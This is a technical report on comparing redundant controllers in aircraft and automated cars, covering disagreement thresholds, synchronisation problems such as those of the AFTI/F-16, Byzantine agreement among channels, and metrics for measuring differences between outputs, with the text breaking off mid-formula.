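# Comparing redundant controllers: disagreement thresholds, fault location and shared failures

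## Why two controllers are compared, and what a comparison can show

Redundant controllers are two or more controllers that compute the same decision separately inside one machine. Engineers install them in aircraft and automated cars, where one wrong command can kill people. Some serve as spares, while others serve as checks, with the machine comparing the two results and treating a large difference as a sign of a fault. This practice dates back at least to Concorde's autopilot computers, according to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris.

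### A flight control computer built as two

On a fly-by-wire Airbus, electrical signals rather than rods and cables connect the pilot's sidestick to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. A computer reads the stick's position, calculates how far the elevator should move, and sends that order to the actuator. If the order is wrong and the elevator swings to its limit, the aircraft may crash. Airworthiness rules forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and they limit the probability of a catastrophic combination of failures to one in a billion per flight hour.

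Airbus meets the single-failure rule by building each computer as two. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the halves as independent computers placed side by side only to make maintenance easier. Each half has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply and program. Both halves, the command channel and the monitoring channel, compute the order at the same time, but only the command channel drives the surface.

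The computer then takes the difference between the two orders and checks it against a preset threshold. A difference above the threshold has no effect unless it lasts for a set period, called the confirmation time. If it does, the channel that detected it uses relays to cut the computer's links to the outside, and the monitoring channel can also put the actuator into standby by switching off its valve. The monitoring channel also compares the surface's measured position with the position it has computed, which detects an actuator that has stopped following its orders.

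The elevator now receives no orders from that computer, right or wrong. Engineers call a computer fail-silent if it stops giving output after a fault. Keeping the function going despite a fault, called fail-operational behaviour, takes more computers. Traverse and colleagues explain that on the A340-600 four computers can control pitch, although one is enough. The primary computer PRIM1 normally controls it. If PRIM1 stops working, PRIM2 takes over, and after PRIM2 a secondary computer, SEC1. Three computers would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft can take off with one already out of order.

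The monitoring channel can also fail. If it fails in a passive state, the failure stays hidden until the command channel fails too, and then the monitoring channel can't catch the fault. Briere and colleagues note that the computers therefore test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, which is at least once a day.

### The same layout in a car

Two neural networks can replace the two halves. Suppose each network receives a car's sensor data and produces a planned path, a list of the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. One path controls the steering and brakes, and the other is used only for comparison. The car drives on while the paths stay close together. If they separate and stay apart, the car abandons both and switches to a fallback, perhaps a controlled stop.

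It is hard to establish from outside how close production cars come to this. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) reported that Tesla put two processors on its board for redundancy and to cross-reference their results, not for speed. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla says its new self-driving chip will help make its cars autonomous* also gave redundancy as the reason. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, lists Tesla as making decisions by consensus between two chips. None of these is Tesla's own engineering description, and a board from 2019 is weak evidence about the cars Tesla builds now.

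Waymo's *look under our trunk* (2026) likens the company's onboard computing to two independent engines. They normally work as one unit, running parallel workloads, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. This kind of redundancy provides a spare, so the system must be able to detect that an engine has failed, but it need not do so by comparing two decisions.

### Channels, modules and faults

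A channel is a complete path from input to output that receives sensor data and computes a decision by itself. For automated driving, *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) includes the sensors and the software for perception, prediction and planning in the channel, and excludes the steering and brake actuators, which all channels share. Two channels may use the same sensors or separate ones. The module is the hardware, program or trained model that processes the sensor data, and does not include the data itself.

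The monitor compares the channels' outputs and declares agreement or disagreement. Where there are three or more channels, a voter can also pass on the output that the majority supports. An Airbus monitoring channel is more than a monitor in this sense, since it computes its own order as well as taking part in the comparison.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between failure, error and fault, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

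If a memory cell in the command channel flips from 0 to 1, the flipped cell is a fault, which stays dormant until the program reads it. The wrong number that then enters the calculation is an error. If that error distorts the elevator order leaving the channel, the channel has failed. The computer as a whole may still be safe, because the failure of a part is only a fault in the larger system, and the comparison is there to contain it.

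The word "fault" fits less well when a neural network misses a pedestrian, because nothing has broken. Automotive standards reserve "fault" for things like flipped bits and frozen software, and call a weakness like the network's a functional insufficiency. Fu and colleagues classified over 2,500 disengagements, occasions on which automated driving ended, that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many as system faults did. The ratio is rough because some companies describe their disengagements in much more detail than others, but it suggests that a comparison that caught only broken hardware would miss most of the problems. Avižienis and colleagues define "fault" broadly enough to include a badly trained network, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on.

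### Two channels, three channels, or a simpler check

If two channels disagree, that is reason enough to stop, but it gives no basis for choosing between them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem on an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar, which ranges by laser. Two measurements cannot produce a majority, so the designers had to either add another channel or trust one of the two more. They trusted the lidar more and used the camera to check it, which they say weakens the benefit of having two different instruments.

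With three channels, a voter can override one that is wrong and keep the system running without interruption. This assumes healthy channels give matching outputs. Identical computers with identical inputs give almost the same outputs, but driving systems of different designs do not. Three sound planners may produce three different paths, leaving no majority. Fu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, regard plain majority voting as unsuitable for such systems.

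Engineers can also check a complex controller with something much simpler. Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024), in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, tried this in a simulated regional jet. Some of their checks compare the full control law's commands with those of the basic backup law. Others test only whether the aircraft's behaviour is plausible. One of these trips if the pilot moves the stick more than halfway to one side in normal flight and the aircraft rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second.

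*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) applies the same thinking to a car's perception software. One part of its monitor checks the positions and shapes of reported objects against a lidar map of occupied space, and another checks for physically impossible motion, such as an object jumping from place to place. A simple checker is easier to get right, but it is also coarse. For example, a test for rolling too slowly will not catch an aileron order that is slightly off.

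### Copies and different designs

Replication is redundancy using identical copies of one module, while diverse redundancy uses modules that designers deliberately made different. Replication protects against faults that affect only one copy, such as a broken chip, but not against design mistakes, because every copy contains them.

CSIRO's guide recommends running identical copies of an AI component, and accepting the output only when they agree, as a remedy for components that may make unethical decisions. This remedy is sound for a defective chip but mostly not for a badly trained network. Two copies of one network that receive the same image will compute the same answer, apart from any randomness in the program or small numerical differences, so they will agree whether the answer is good or bad.

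Airbus mixes the two approaches. The command and monitoring channels inside one computer have basically the same hardware design but run different programs. Separate computers differ more. On the A320, Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers around one type of microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers around another type and to a different functional specification. Briere and colleagues count four software packages, though one would be functionally sufficient.

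Traverse and colleagues cite two flights as evidence that the expense was worthwhile. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both elevator and aileron computers stopped working; a batch of them contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in one component disabled the logic of all three primary computers until they were reset. In both cases, the engineers say the computers of the other type improved the system's availability. Two flights are little evidence, and the engineers are judging their own design, but the flights show that identical computers can fail together in service. Neither flight involved a wrong order getting past a comparison, which is a separate danger.

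### Four cases

Suppose the correct elevator order is 5 degrees and the monitor accepts a difference of up to 1 degree between two channels. There are then four ways the channels' orders can compare with the correct order and with each other. The orders in the table are invented.

| Case | The two orders | Result of the comparison | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right and alike | 5.0° and 5.2° | Agreement | Nothing is wrong |
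| One wrong | 5.0° and 12.0° | Disagreement | One order is usable, but the comparison does not identify it |
| Both wrong and different | 12.0° and −3.0° | Disagreement | Neither order is usable |
| Both wrong and alike | 12.0° and 12.1° | Agreement | A wrong order reaches the elevator |

Fu and colleagues used real driving software to produce a case in which one channel is wrong. They ran three systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, one after another through identical simulated traffic, while a script drove the car so that no system's decisions could change the scene. In one run, a cyclist cut quickly across the car's route. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, whereas Autoware.Auto tracked it from the moment it reached the crossroads. Apollo was the most capable system overall, with 2 missed objects against 4 for Autoware.Auto and 17 for openpilot, so a rule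 of always believing the better channel would have picked the wrong one here. The test covered only eleven traffic scenarios at one junction, all in clear weather, but that was enough for its purpose of showing that such cases exist.

A disagreement between the channels does not show whether one is wrong or both are. Switching from a faulty channel to the other helps if only one is wrong, but replaces one bad command with another if both are. In either case, the disagreement raises an alarm. If both channels are wrong in the same way, there is no alarm and the monitor accepts a faulty output, which is called a missed detection.

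A coincident failure occurs when both channels are wrong on the same input. If they also fail in the same way from a shared cause, it is a common-mode failure. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally lead to similar errors, while independent faults usually lead to distinct ones. Independent faults can still produce similar errors, especially when the error is an omission. For example, two perception modules may miss the same pedestrian for unrelated reasons, and both will then report an empty road.

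The Airbus layout is also vulnerable to shared causes of failure. According to Hübener and colleagues, designers usually develop both channels of a flight control computer from a single set of requirements. Comparing the channels will reveal a programming error in one of them, but a mistake in the requirements affects both, so they issue the same wrong command. The same paper attributes nearly all serious incidents and accidents involving software to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, which is why its simpler checks have their own requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in 1990s studies of character recognition, the value of diversity depended on whether the channels failed at the same time and whether their failures were identical. If one network misreads a 7 as a 1 and another misreads it as a 4, the disagreement at least raises an alarm.

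The table omits the case where both channels are right but their outputs differ. A car that comes up behind a parked van can wait or go round it, and two good planners may produce different plans. If the monitor declares a disagreement, it is a false alarm because neither channel is faulty. Elevator orders allow fewer acceptable choices, but healthy channels still differ because sensors are slightly inaccurate and the two halves of the computer do not run in step. The threshold has to allow for these differences, so the monitor does not detect a fault that shifts the order by less than the threshold.

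The designer of such a comparison must therefore decide how much difference to allow. When the difference exceeds that limit, the designer needs to know which part is at fault. In one test in *The Safety Shell* (2023), a study of automated driving with parallel channels, one channel placed a pedestrian some distance from the road and the other placed the same pedestrian close to it. The two positions alone do not show which is right, or whether a sensor or a module caused the error. The monitor's record of agreements also cannot show when both channels are wrong together, because the monitor records matching wrong answers as agreements.

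## Giving both controllers the same inputs at the same time

Two healthy channels running the same program would issue identical orders if they received identical inputs, started from identical memory and did identical arithmetic. Designers have to arrange each of these conditions. The monitor compares only the two orders, so it can't distinguish a difference caused by timing from one caused by a broken processor.

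### How healthy channels come to disagree

A flight control computer repeats a cycle, called a frame, in which it samples the sensors, calculates a command and sends it out. The basic loop on NASA's F-8, an early fly-by-wire research jet, took 20 milliseconds (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986, *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems*). If two computers run on separate clocks, their frames start at different moments. This gap, called skew, keeps changing because no two clocks run at exactly the same rate.

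Suppose a pilot pulls the stick so fast that the correct elevator order rises by 60 degrees per second. If one computer samples the stick 20 milliseconds after the other, their orders differ by 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 degrees. That exceeds the 1-degree threshold used in the earlier example, although both computers are working perfectly. The difference vanishes when the stick is held still, so timing skew matters most during manoeuvres. Rushby (1991), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model*, adds that control laws multiply their inputs by a gain, which also enlarges any difference between the inputs. Cars have the same problem. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels a metre between camera frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart. Designers can also exploit this effect by feeding alternate frames to two identical agents.

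Separate sensors can also cause disagreement. Designers often give each channel its own sensors so that one faulty sensor cannot affect both channels, but even two working sensors rarely give exactly the same reading. Rushby mentions that the experimental X-31 aircraft switched to a backup mode four times in its first nine flights, usually because its two sources of air data, such as airspeed, disagreed.

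Small input differences matter more when a program accumulates them. Many control laws contain an integrator, a running sum that removes errors that would otherwise persist. In each frame, the program adds K × e × Δt to the sum, where e is the difference between the pitch rate the pilot wants and the aircraft's actual pitch rate, Δt is the length of the frame and K is a constant. As long as e is not zero, the sum changes and the elevator keeps moving.

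Let K be 0.5, and let the monitoring channel's gyro read 0.1 degrees per second higher than the command channel's. The command channel moves the elevator until its own gyro shows no error, and then its sum stops changing. The monitoring channel's gyro still shows an error of 0.1 degrees per second. Nothing that channel computes reaches the elevator, so the error never goes away and the sum keeps changing. After t seconds the two sums differ by

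0.5 × 0.1 × t = 0.05t degrees.

The difference is negligible after one second but reaches the 1-degree threshold after 20 seconds. Without the integrator, the same mismatch between gyros would have caused a small, constant difference and no alarm. An integrator also preserves any initial difference, so two channels that start from different sums can stay apart even if their inputs match from then on. A learned controller that carries memory from frame to frame can diverge in the same way.

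Rushby considers decision points in the program even more serious. If a control law uses one formula below 170 knots and another above, two channels reading 169 and 171 knots will use different formulas, and their commands may differ widely even though their readings are close.

Even with identical inputs and memory, parallel processors can give different results, because they round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order each time. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is usually tiny, but it fails any test for exact equality and can occasionally change which of two nearly equal options a network chooses. The time taken can also vary. In *Dependable Neural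 Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) suspect that two similar neural networks may not produce their results at exactly the same time, though they offer only preliminary measurements.

### The AFTI/F-16 flight tests

The AFTI/F-16 (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration) combined skew, sensor noise, integrators and decision points. NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy tested this experimental fighter in the 1980s. Three identical digital computers controlled it, with a simpler analog unit as backup. The airframe was unstable in pitch, so it could not fly without a working control system.

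General Dynamics, the manufacturer, left the three computers unsynchronised. According to Rushby's workshop slides, *What FM can offer DFCS Design*, the company believed that synchronising them would create a single point of failure through lightning and electromagnetic interference. The computers exchanged sensor readings and each averaged the good ones, but at different times, so their inputs still differed.

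The monitoring software first declared working channels failed while the aircraft was on the ground. The engineers reduced the gains and widened the output threshold to 15 percent plus an allowance for how fast the command was changing. Vibration from firing the gun set off more false alarms.

*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) reconstructs the best-known incident, which occurred on flight 44. In some control modes, a part of the program called a fader removed the pilot's rudder-pedal commands below 170 knots. The pilot was flying at 170 knots with the pedal fully pressed. Because of skew and sensor noise, the computers' airspeed values differed by 3 knots, so the fader let a different amount of the pedal command through in each computer. Those amounts became the starting values of three integrators, and the computers' commands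 to the canards, small control surfaces near the nose, diverged.

Each computer then declared that the other two had failed, although no hardware had failed. The analog backup should have taken over, but the designers had assumed two simultaneous failures were impossible and the software did not handle them. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one digital channel in control.

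Before the flight, engineers had tested those control modes on the ground for months and the fader many times. On the test bench, the airspeed difference had never been large enough to cause the problem, and nobody had controlled or measured the skew. Engineers knew a multiple failure was possible, and after three earlier single-channel failure indications, the project had accepted it as an allowable risk.

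Another false alarm came from a software switch that selected a path through the roll control law. One computer could change path before the others. The engineers made the computers vote on the switch position and tested the change extensively in simulation, but the next attempt at the manoeuvre produced another failure indication. The computers were voting correctly, but the program was still using the old, unvoted value. Mackall calls this the only coding error found in flight.

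Regenie and colleagues count nine flight control failures in 177.2 flight hours, and trace seven to skew in combination with complex control laws and complex redundancy software. The synchronised F-8 flew about 1,750 hours with no false alarms apart from those related to hardware problems. The difference may not be due to synchronisation alone, because the F-8 also had much simpler control laws. An unsynchronised backup system called REBUS, tested on the same F-8, also showed no anomalies on the ground or in flight. Its control law did little more than get the aircraft home, and its three channels used separate sensors and exchanged no data.

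Regenie and colleagues conclude that the choice between synchronous and asynchronous operation did not by itself determine how many problems a system had. Mackall states more firmly that systems that vote and compare across channels must work from matching inputs. The two views are compatible. REBUS exchanged no data, the F-8 exchanged data synchronously, and the AFTI/F-16 exchanged data and compared results while running on unsynchronized clocks. A few very different aircraft are not enough to separate the effect of timing from that of complexity, but the AFTI/F-16 shows how asynchronous operation and complexity can make each other's problems worse.

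### Making the channels match, and what it costs

Synchronising the frames removes most of the skew. On the F-8, the three computers signalled one another at set points in their programs so that all three reached the same point before continuing. The remaining skew was typically under 10 microseconds. If the elevator command is rising at 60 degrees per second, a skew of 10 microseconds makes the computers' commands differ by 0.0006 degrees.

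Synchronisation makes each channel depend on signals from the others. If a signal arrives outside its allotted time, the other channels treat the sender as failed. During early F-8 testing, a channel sometimes lost synchronisation, and sometimes all three failed to synchronise when the power came on. The engineers had placed the synchronisation in a part of the program where the timing varied, and they took steps to fix this before flight. This was the kind of shared failure that General Dynamics wanted to avoid, although lightning did not cause it. A missed signal can also help reveal a fault in a computer. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Shuttle ALT Free Flight 1* describes a Space Shuttle computer that failed to synchronise during preflight checks. Technicians replaced it, and its memory later showed a machine check error, which is a fault reported by the processor itself.

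Once the frames are in step, the channels can exchange sensor readings and select one value before computing anything. The F-8 software took the middle of three good readings. Given 169, 170 and 300 knots, it would select 170, whereas an average would give 213. If every channel applies the same rule to the same three numbers, they all start from the same input, and the mismatch between gyros in the integrator example no longer matters.

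But if the rule selects a wrong value, every channel uses it. Rushby describes such a rule on the X-29A, an experimental aircraft with one airspeed probe on the nose and two on the sides. The software used the nose reading whenever it was within a set threshold of both side readings. The threshold was large because the probes read differently in some kinds of flight. If the nose probe had failed and read zero at low speed, its reading would still have passed the test, and the aircraft would have gone out of control. Engineers found this flaw in simulation after the aircraft had made 162 flights. Comparing the channels' commands would not have revealed the error, because all the channels would have used the same false airspeed.

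Too much traffic on a connection can also cause failures. The onboard computer of HiMAT, a remotely piloted NASA aircraft, failed in ground tests because it spent too long handling data from the ground station, at the expense of other critical tasks. On flight 15 of the AFTI/F-16, the weapons management unit malfunctioned and requested a change of control mode 50 times a second. The flight computers responded by changing mode five times a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Analysis showed that if the aircraft had been manoeuvring, the differences between surface positions in the various modes would have looked like failures and shut down the whole digital system.

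Giving both channels the same inputs does not remove a difference already stored in memory, for instance after one channel restarts. Designers can reduce that difference by equalising the channels' internal state, which means moving each integrator towards the other. In the integrator example, the gyro mismatch widens the gap between the two sums by 0.05 degrees per second. If equalisation closes the gap at a rate of half its size per second, the two effects balance at 0.1 degrees, so the gap stops growing there and the false alarm at 20 seconds no longer occurs.

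Equalisation hides real faults by the same mechanism. Without it, a broken gyro that reads 0.9 degrees per second too high would widen the gap by 0.45 degrees per second and pass the threshold in just over two seconds. With equalisation, the gap settles at 0.9 degrees, below the threshold, so the monitor never reacts, and the corrections carry part of the gyro's error into the healthy channel. Limiting the size of the corrections reduces the danger but brings back some of the drift.

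In lockstep execution, the strictest form of synchronisation, the channels perform the same step at the same time and the monitor checks that their results are exactly equal. The threshold can then be zero, so even a fault that changes a single bit of the result causes a disagreement. Rushby, himself a researcher in fault-tolerant flight control, reports that researchers in the field prefer synchronised channels with exact matching, largely because of experiences like the AFTI/F-16's. His report gives a machine-checked proof for a design of this type, but the design, like all replication, does not protect against design faults. The two halves of an Airbus computer cannot use exact matching because they run different programs. On parallel processors, exact matching also requires a fixed order of arithmetic, which usually slows the computation somewhat.

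deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a looser form for redundant AI modules. All modules process one frame of input, wait until they have agreed on a result, and only then take the next. Modules that carry a memory or a continuing plan must agree on changes to that too. The waiting adds delay. Modules could start the next frame early and undo the work if agreement fails, but deVadoss and Artzt note that designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer to keep them in step.

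### Agreeing on an input when the source may be faulty

Exchanging readings makes the inputs match only if every channel receives the same readings. A faulty source can send different values to different receivers. For example, its output voltage may be between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads a 0 and another a 1. The receivers can compare the values they received, but one of them may be faulty too.

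Pease, Shostak and Lamport treated this as a separate problem in their 1980 paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Each processor holds a private value, such as a sensor reading, and the processors can communicate only by messages between pairs. Interactive consistency requires all healthy processors to end up with the same value for every processor, and the value for each healthy processor must be its actual private value. If the messages are unsigned, tolerating t faulty processors takes at least 3t + 1 processors in total, so four for one fault and seven for two. Before their paper, people generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

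An example shows why three units are too few. Unit A reads the airspeed and sends it to B and C, which then send each other the value they received. At most one of the three is faulty.

| Faulty unit | A sends to B | A sends to C | B receives from A, then C | C receives from A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 168 | 168 | 168, 172 | (C is faulty) |
| A | 168 | 172 | 168, 172 | 172, 168 |
| B | 172 | 172 | (B is faulty) | 172, 168 |

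When C is faulty, A is healthy and read 168, so B must settle on 168. When B is faulty, A is healthy and read 172, so C must settle on 172. In the third case A is faulty, and B receives the same messages as when C was faulty, so it must again choose 168. C receives the same messages as when B was faulty, so it chooses 172. The two healthy units now hold different airspeeds, and if their control law has a decision point at 170 knots, they will take different paths. No other rule avoids this, because a rule can use only the messages received. Further rounds of messages don't help either, because a faulty unit can keep sending whatever a healthy one would have sent in the other situation.

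A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to B, C and D, each passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the middle of its three numbers. If A is healthy and C is faulty, B and D each hold two correct copies of A's reading and one arbitrary number, so the middle one is correct. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all healthy and pass on their numbers unchanged. They all hold the same three, say 168, 171 and 172, and all choose 171, which may be the wrong airspeed but is the same in every channel. Agreeing on this one reading takes nine messages, compared with three just to send it out, and each message is another connection between channels that were supposed to be independent.

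Digital signatures reduce the number needed to tolerate one fault back to three. If A signs its readings, C can't pass off an invented number as A's. If A sends two different signed readings, B and C can exchange them, conclude that A is faulty, and use a prearranged default value.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, gave the problem its usual name. In the paper, generals who can communicate only by messenger must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Solutions generally also rely on timing. Dolev et al. (1982), for example, assume that the processors can exchange information in several synchronised rounds. The synchronisation therefore has to tolerate a faulty clock, or one faulty unit could disrupt the procedure meant to contain it.

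Two channels that shut down together when they disagree can compare the readings they received and stop if these differ, without working out whether the source or one of the channels was at fault. They need the extra participants only if they must carry on with an agreed value.

deVadoss and Artzt apply the same arithmetic to AI, with four modules to tolerate one that misbehaves arbitrarily. The bound assumes that no more than one of the four is faulty at a time. It also applies to units that must reach agreement among themselves by exchanging messages. Three modules are still enough for the majority voting described earlier, if they already share an agreed input and the voter is reliable.

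## Measuring how far apart two outputs are

Because healthy channels can differ slightly, the monitor needs a consistency metric, a rule that expresses the difference between two outputs as a single number. A metric that suits an elevator command does not suit a list of pedestrians or a planned path. Each metric also ignores some kinds of difference, which no threshold can detect.

### Commands

The strictest metric is the bit-for-bit comparison used in lockstep channels. It is 0 if the two outputs match exactly and 1 if any bit differs, so a rounding difference in the last digit scores the same as a command in the wrong direction.

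For a single command, the monitor can take the absolute difference, |u₁ − u₂|. How much a given difference matters depends on the circumstances. In a gentle turn, a car's sideways acceleration is roughly

v² × δ / L,

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the axles. Let L be 2.8 metres, and let two channels' steering orders differ by 1 degree. At 5 metres per second, the resulting accelerations differ by 0.16 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At 30 metres per second they differ by 5.6, enough to move the car out of its lane in about a second. The absolute difference is 1 degree in both cases. Directions cause another problem, because headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, but plain subtraction gives 358.

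A channel that issues several commands at once needs a metric that can combine degrees of steering with metres per second squared of braking. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, scales each difference by how much it varies when nothing is wrong. If d is the list of differences, the distance is

D = √(dᵀ S⁻¹ d),

where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each difference normally varies and how closely the differences vary together. For two commands this becomes

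D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the differences divided by their usual spread (the standard deviation), and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose one channel usually runs slightly late, so that its steering and braking lag together in a bend and ρ is 0.9. If both commands lag by one standard deviation, D is about 1. If the steering lags by one standard deviation and the braking is ahead by one, D is about 4.5. Checking the two absolute differences separately would miss this unusual combination, because each difference is ordinary by itself.

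The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a difference is, not how dangerous it is. If the engineers calculate S from drives in which a sensor had an unnoticed fault, S will include the fault's effects as normal variation, and D will stay small when they recur.

### Detected objects

Perception software puts a box around each object it detects. To compare two lists of boxes, the monitor first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. A common measure is intersection over union:

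IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes ranges from 0 if they do not overlap to 1 if they are identical. The monitor can treat two boxes with an IoU above, say, 0.5 as the same object and then count the unmatched objects.

This limit is much stricter for small objects. A box around a 4-metre car can be 1.3 metres too far forward and still match, while a box around a pedestrian half a metre deep stops matching at 17 centimetres. The count also gives every object equal weight, so a parked car behind the vehicle adds as much to it as a child in front.

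Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tested a check of this kind in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a short function that a programmer writes to flag outputs of a machine-learning model that are probably wrong. One of their assertions projected the boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and compared them with the boxes from a camera detector. It took 11 lines of code, not counting helper functions. The researchers ran it on NuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand. In 98 percent of them, the detectors' output contained a real error.

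That figure is the precision, the share of alarms that were correct. They did not measure recall, the share of all errors that the check caught. An object that both detectors miss never raises an alarm. The camera detector was poor, scoring 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, so it made many errors. With two good detectors, harmless mismatches would probably make up a larger share of the alarms.

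Kang and colleagues' example code is also one-sided. It counts lidar boxes that overlap no camera box, but not camera boxes that overlap no lidar box, so a pedestrian that only the camera detects adds nothing to the count. In a flagged image in the appendix to *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, both detectors are wrong. The camera detector misses a car on the right, and the lidar detector overestimates the size of a truck on the left.

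*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a system that transfers detected objects from one view of a stereo camera to the other and looks for any that are missing.

Hand-written checks did less well on a harder task in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022). The task was to find vehicles and people that human annotators had failed to label in driving data, by comparing the labels with a lidar detector's output. The researchers inspected up to ten of the highest-ranked suspects in each scene of a public Lyft dataset. Of those flagged by a hand-written assertion, 39 percent were real omissions when ranked by the detector's confidence, and 32 percent when ranked at random.

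Their own system, Fixy, reached 69 percent. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each type of object, and ranks an unlabelled detection higher if its size and its movement between frames are plausible. On the researchers' own data, Fixy beat the confidence ranking by only 76 percent to 71. They also searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 missing objects, of which Fixy had found 18. One scene is little evidence about recall, but it shows that precise alarms can still leave many errors undetected. Fixy works on recordings, so these results do not show how well it would monitor a moving car.

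Two channels may detect the same object and still make different predictions about it. If each assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, the monitor can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second channels give to the same outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The result is 0 if the probabilities match. It usually changes if the channels swap places, and it is infinite if the second channel rules out something the first considers possible.

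The divergence does not depend on what the outcomes mean. If one channel gives 90 percent to "van" and 10 percent to "lorry" and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is 1.76, though the car would probably drive the same way in either case. If one channel gives a pedestrian a 10 percent chance of stepping into the road and the other gives 1 percent, the divergence is only 0.14.

### Planned paths

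If one channel plans positions p₁ to pₙ and the other plans q₁ to qₙ for the same moments, two common metrics are

average displacement = (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n

end-point displacement = |pₙ − qₙ|.

The average can hide a short but large gap among many small ones, and the end-point displacement ignores everything before the end. A third option is the largest gap. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues use it in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, but for recent positions rather than planned ones. In a simulated factory, they track each worker with a radio tag and a camera, and the two tracks count as consistent only if they stay within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second. From 1,000 simulated samples, they conclude with at least 95 percent probability that workers with consistent tracks are within 80 centimetres of the reported position.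 Two tracks can therefore be much closer to each other than to the worker's true position.

All three metrics compare positions at the same moment, so two plans that follow the same lane at 19 and 20 metres per second are 3 metres apart after three seconds. Dynamic time warping removes this gap by stretching the time axis until the paths line up, but Balakrishnan and colleagues consider such methods generally too slow for live monitoring. Stretching time would also hide whether the car reaches a crossing before or after a cyclist.

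An example with invented numbers shows a more basic problem. A crate one metre wide lies in the middle of an empty one-way road, 30 metres ahead of a car that is 1.8 metres wide and travelling at 10 metres per second. Channel A plans to pass on the left and channel B on the right. At one-second intervals, each plan is 0.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 metres from the centre line, so the plans are 1, 3, 4, 3, 1 and 0 metres apart. Both clear the crate by about half a metre. A system that averaged them would drive along the centre line and hit the crate.

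In a second case, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a fallen tree. Channel A places the tree 45 metres ahead and plans to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. Channel B places it at 46 metres and plans to brake at 4.4. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where a is the braking rate, so plan A needs 44.4 metres and plan B needs 45.5. If the tree is really 45 metres away, the car stops just short of it under plan A and hits it at about 2 metres per second under plan B.

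| | Opposite sides of the crate | Braking for the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement over 6 seconds | 2.0 m | 0.6 m |
| Largest displacement | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| End-point displacement | 0 m | 1.0 m |
| Outcome | Both plans are safe | Plan B hits the tree |

Any threshold on average displacement that catches the braking difference also raises a false alarm at the crate. End-point displacement correctly ranks the braking difference above the one at the crate, but only by luck. A plan that drives straight through the crate ends in the same place as one that goes round it, so the end-point displacement between them is also zero.

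### Testing a plan against the other channel's world model

Both examples become easier to handle if the monitor compares the plans' consequences. Each driving channel has a world model, its estimate of where objects are, how they will move and where the road runs. The monitor can test channel A's plan in channel B's world model, and vice versa, and count a difference only if it changes the risk. Fu and colleagues propose this check as part of Daruma, their design for choosing between channels. They use two plans that avoid an obstacle on opposite sides to show how the check prevents needless disengagements.

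*The Safety Shell* gives a formula for the risk of channel j's plan in channel i's world model at a future time τ:

Rᵢⱼ(τ) = Σ P(τ) × S(τ).

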